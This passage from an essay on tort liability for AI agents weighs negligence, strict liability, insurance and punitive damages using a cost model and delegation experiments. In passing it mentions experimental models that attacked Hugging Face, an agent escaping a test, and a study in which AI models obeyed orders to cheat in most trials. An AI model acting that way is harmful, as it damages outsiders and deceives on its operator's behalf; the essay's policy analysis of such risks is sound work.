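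This is a serious problem with relying on negligence for AI agents, because a company can start another thousand of them in an afternoon. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, also asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. In the model, supervision still leaves a 0.4% chance of an accident every year.

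A proposal from LawAI, a research institute, would instead adapt negligence law to AI agents. Courts would decide in broad categories, and in the victim's favour, whether a company owed a duty of care. To keep liability from extending too far, they would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the company broke that duty and whether the harm was too remote. This would help victims of careless companies, but victims of careful ones would still get nothing.

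Current American law makes it hard to impose strict liability for common activities, which is one reason it treats the keeper of a bear more harshly than the owner of a dog. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon and ask only whether it is dangerous. If they keep it, strict liability could become harder to apply to AI agents as more companies use them and the total harm they do grows.

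If customers know how dangerous a product is, they will pay less for it, so its maker has a reason to improve it even if it isn't liable. But this doesn't protect strangers. Hugging Face wasn't a customer for the experimental models that attacked it, so it couldn't have protected itself by buying safer ones. Customers who underestimate a danger will also buy too much of the product unless its price includes the harm. Shavell considers this a reason for strict liability.

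Strict liability also has a weakness when a developer and a deployer share every loss. If each always pays half, whichever one has to hire the supervisor gains nothing by doing so, because it spends 30 to save itself 30. Negligence avoids this because a company pays for the whole loss if it alone was careless. Shavell therefore thinks negligence works better when several parties act independently. A developer and a deployer that already have a contract could also agree on who supervises and who pays for it.

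Both rules lose some of their effect if courts excuse harms that nobody expected. Shavell discusses a dog that drinks nitroglycerin left at a mine and then explodes, injuring people nearby. He argues that excusing the mine can do harm even though nobody could have planned for such an accident, because courts find it hard to tell which accidents people could have foreseen, and because the excuse gives people less reason to learn about risks. A developer that isn't liable for unexpected harms likewise has less reason to run tests that could reveal them.

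### Firms that cannot pay

Even when the law holds them fully liable, some firms don't bear the full cost of the harm they cause, because they can't pay more than they have. Suppose the firm in the model has only $4 million. Without supervision, it has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, an expected loss of $40,000. Supervision cuts the chance to 0.4% and the expected loss to $16,000, but the supervisor costs $30,000, bringing the total to $46,000. Full legal liability therefore isn't enough to make the firm supervise.

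Negligence works better here too. A firm would stop supervising only if it had less than $3 million, compared with $5 million under strict liability. A firm with $4 million, for example, would still pay 30 to avoid an expected loss of 40.

A poor firm also has little reason to insure itself, because most of the premium for the full $10 million of cover would be for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. Governments could make insurance compulsory, as many do for drivers. That would encourage supervision if the insurer can see whether the firm supervises its agent. The fair premium would be 40 with supervision and 100 without, so the firm would pay 30 for a supervisor. If the insurer can't tell and charges every firm the same, the firm saves 30 by dismissing him.

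Agents keep logs that an insurer could inspect, which drivers mostly don't. But insurers would also have to estimate how often agents go wrong and how courts will treat those failures. Douglas reports in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that models fail in unpredictable ways, which makes both foreseeability and causation difficult for the industry.

Another remedy is to make a richer company pay as well, if it has some control over the poorer one. A developer that would have to pay for its customers' accidents could refuse to supply firms that run agents unsupervised. Governments could also ban firms below a certain size from using dangerous agents, but Shavell calls this blunt because it would exclude some small firms whose agents do more good than harm.

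Even the richest developers couldn't pay for the worst disasters. A company worth $500 billion has no more to lose from causing $5 trillion of damage than from causing $500 billion. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) argues for changing American law so that AI companies are liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, Weil discusses existing doctrines courts could use, including strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and proposes a larger role for punitive damages.

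One proposal would use punitive damages to make companies pay for part of the risk of a disaster before it happens. If an agent escapes from a test and does $1 million of damage, but could easily have done far more, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. Shavell thinks damages above the actual harm usually do more bad than good, but he makes an exception for people who would otherwise often escape liability. A company that would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a disaster is in much the same position.

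It is hard to put a figure on a disaster that didn't happen. Two juries could differ by a factor of a thousand in their estimates of the harm the Hugging Face attack might have led to. It would be safer for a court or regulator to publish in advance a method for making these estimates, though there is little data to base one on.

### Too much liability

Liability can also make companies too careful. Suppose the firm could go further and have a person approve every command, which would cost another 50 and cut the expected harm from 40 to 20. That would waste 30. But if courts charged the firm three times the harm, it would spend the 50 to save 60 in damages.

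If judges and juries sometimes mistakenly find careful firms negligent, firms will take excessive precautions. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that jurors may treat an AI's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable, and as proof that the safeguards were inadequate. Jurors who know that an accident happened find it hard to judge how likely it looked beforehand.

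Companies may also give up useful agents. A clinic's agent might be worth 60 a year to the clinic and another 30 to patients, who get appointments sooner. If the agent costs 70 in total, including supervision, the combined benefit of 90 exceeds the cost. But if the clinic has to pay the full 70 and can't charge patients for the shorter wait, it will do without the agent. Economists call such unpaid benefits positive externalities. They are a better reason to subsidise the agent than to let the clinic pay less when the agent injures someone, since paying less for injuries also makes the clinic less careful.

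Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the American liability system spends a dollar or more on lawyers, courts and people's time for every dollar that victims receive. If a threat of liability doesn't change anyone's behaviour, much of that money is wasted.

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas has argued against letting each state write its own rules for AI. According to Weil (2025) in *The Case for AI Liability*, Frazier thinks that a patchwork of liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers, and that it is too early to rely on ordinary accident law because the norms for AI are still forming. But if companies pay for little of the harm while those norms form, running agents without much supervision may become the norm.

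The argument about small firms is stronger. Most people would rather pay $100 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $10,000. Shavell shows that when defendants dislike risk and cannot insure against it, the best level of damages is lower than the harm. A florist who uses an agent to take orders may be in that position if no insurer will cover it. This is a real reason to reduce the florist's liability, but it depends on the florist's finances and the insurance market. It would apply equally to a delivery van that nobody would insure, and would not apply to a bank that used the same agent.

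Such firms might be helped by a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a published standard. If the standard required supervision, the firm in the model would pay 30 and know that it was protected, without having to guess what a jury would think. The firm would therefore have a reason to supervise, which is the opposite of the incentive created by a discount for autonomy.

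The effect of a safe harbour depends on the standard it sets. Suppose it required only that the firm keep a log, which costs 10 and lowers the expected harm from 100 to 90. The firm would keep the log, dismiss the supervisor and leave its victims to bear the 90. A standard that was sensible when written could become this weak within a year or two as agents become more capable. Even under a good standard, victims bear the remaining 40 unless an insurance fund compensates them. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) compares several approaches to liability for AI agents and recommends more work on combining them. One sensible combination would protect firms that meet the standard from punitive damages but still make them compensate their victims.

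### Punishing people who delegate

The argument so far assumes that people respond to incentives as the model predicts. Experiments on delegation offer some evidence about whether people are more lenient towards someone who hands a decision to another person, and whether the prospect of leniency makes people delegate more.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, divided students in Zurich into groups of four. The first player could split 20 points fairly (five each) or unfairly (nine each for the first two players and one each for the last two), or let the second player choose. Afterwards, one of the last two players could give up a point to deduct up to seven from the others. Each point was worth about $2.40.

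First players lost an average of 4.27 points when they chose the unfair split themselves. When they delegated and the second player chose it, they lost only 1.31, while the second player lost 3.96. People seemed to delegate to avoid punishment: 17% of first players delegated when nobody could punish, and 56% did when somebody could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice on average.

An AI agent can't lose points, so another version of the experiment is more relevant. In it, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. First players lost 2.98 points when the die chose the unfair split and 4.64 when they chose it themselves, so they lost about 36% less when a device decided. If courts reduced the liability of the firm in the model by the same proportion for unsupervised acts, it would pay 64 without a supervisor and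 70 with one, so it would save 6 by dismissing him.

Blame can shift even when the delegate has no real choice. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that people punished selfish players less when they acted through an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair outcomes. But Garofalo and Rott, in their experiment for *Shifting blame?*, found that when a spokesperson announced an unfair decision and there was room to shift the blame, people punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more.

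None of these delegates was an AI. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) compared human and machine delegates. Participants had five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles. They then chose whether to count their own score or a delegate's. The delegate was either another participant or an algorithm that made mistakes about as often as the participants did. The result affected a third person's pay, and that person could reward or punish the choice.

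When things went well, it made no difference whether the delegate was a human or a machine. When things went badly, people who had relied on a machine were treated significantly more leniently than those who had relied on a person. This experiment is closer to an accident with an AI agent than the Zurich experiment was, because the delegate failed at a task rather than choosing to be unfair. But participants didn't seem to expect the leniency, and were no more likely to delegate to a machine than to a person.

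Taking a machine's advice may not bring the same leniency. *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) found that people held selfish decision makers more responsible when they had followed advice from an AI than when they had followed advice from a person, but punished them equally in both cases. Perhaps this is because someone who takes advice still makes the decision. If so, a manager who approves an agent's plan might get less sympathy than one who never looked at it, which would also reward people for not supervising.

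### Dice, dials and dishonesty

People may also behave worse when they delegate, even if nobody will punish them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 Americans to report ten rolls of a die. Participants earned one cent per point reported, so a dishonest participant could report every roll as a six and earn 60 cents.

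When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they wrote rules telling a machine what to report for each number, about 75% were. Among those who trained the machine by choosing a set of examples, about half chose the honest set. The remaining participants set a goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15% of them chose full accuracy. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results.

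Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier on the conscience, because people can get the benefit without spelling out the lie. They mention a real pricing program for landlords that was advertised as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" and engaged in unlawful price fixing.

Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so participants who clicked at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time, close to the 15% observed. The main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead, so the dial did encourage cheating, but probably by less than the drop from 95% to 15% suggests.

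The researchers separately tested written instructions, which is how people usually direct today's agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't ask machines to cheat noticeably more than they asked other people to. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, people asked for slightly more cheating from machines, wanting them to declare 83% of the income on average, compared with 85% for human delegates.

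The delegates differed much more. When told to cheat as much as possible, people obeyed about 25% to 40% of the time, even though they earned more by obeying. The AI models obeyed about 60% of the time in the tax experiment and 95% in the dice experiment. These were older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current ones may behave differently. Still, an employee who refuses a dishonest order protects outsiders from his employer, and a company that replaces him with an obedient AI agent removes that protection. This is a reason to hold the company at least as responsible for the agent as it was for the employee.

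Delegating to a machine doesn't always make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that it made them less selfish in a game where players must contribute to a common fund to avoid a shared loss. People may plan more responsibly when they have to set a policy in advance.

### From students to companies

None of these experiments tested whether lighter liability makes companies supervise their agents less. Participants couldn't pay for a supervisor and played for small sums, such as up to 60 cents with the dice and about $20 in the main Zurich experiment. A company has lawyers, insurers and a reputation, and different people in it may make the decision, do the work and pay for the damage.

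Some of these differences might make companies better at avoiding blame than students. When Bartling and Fischbacher had people play their game ten times, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and the punishers grew no stricter. Companies get far more practice. Bartling and Fischbacher also quote a consultancy that advertised temporary executives who would make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent managers could start "untainted".

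The experiments also measured how much people wanted to punish, not what a court would make a company pay. A judge in a negligence case has to ask what a careful company would have done, and a victim's medical bills are the same whether a person or a machine made the mistake. The leniency that Feier and colleagues found is most likely to matter where jurors have discretion, such as when they divide fault between companies or set punitive damages. Even there, the studies of driverless cars suggest that jurors might be harsher on the machine's maker than on an ordinary defendant.

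Liability may not always change behaviour outside the laboratory either. Shavell notes that the threat of a lawsuit may have little effect on how people drive, because they already fear being hurt or prosecuted. A company whose agent damages a stranger's computers has much less to fear apart from a lawsuit, so liability probably matters more to it than to a driver. Researchers could measure the effect on companies by comparing what similar ones spend on supervision in places with different liability rules. California's ban on the autonomy defence may not be a good test, because courts would probably have rejected the defence anyway, and companies may never have counted on it.
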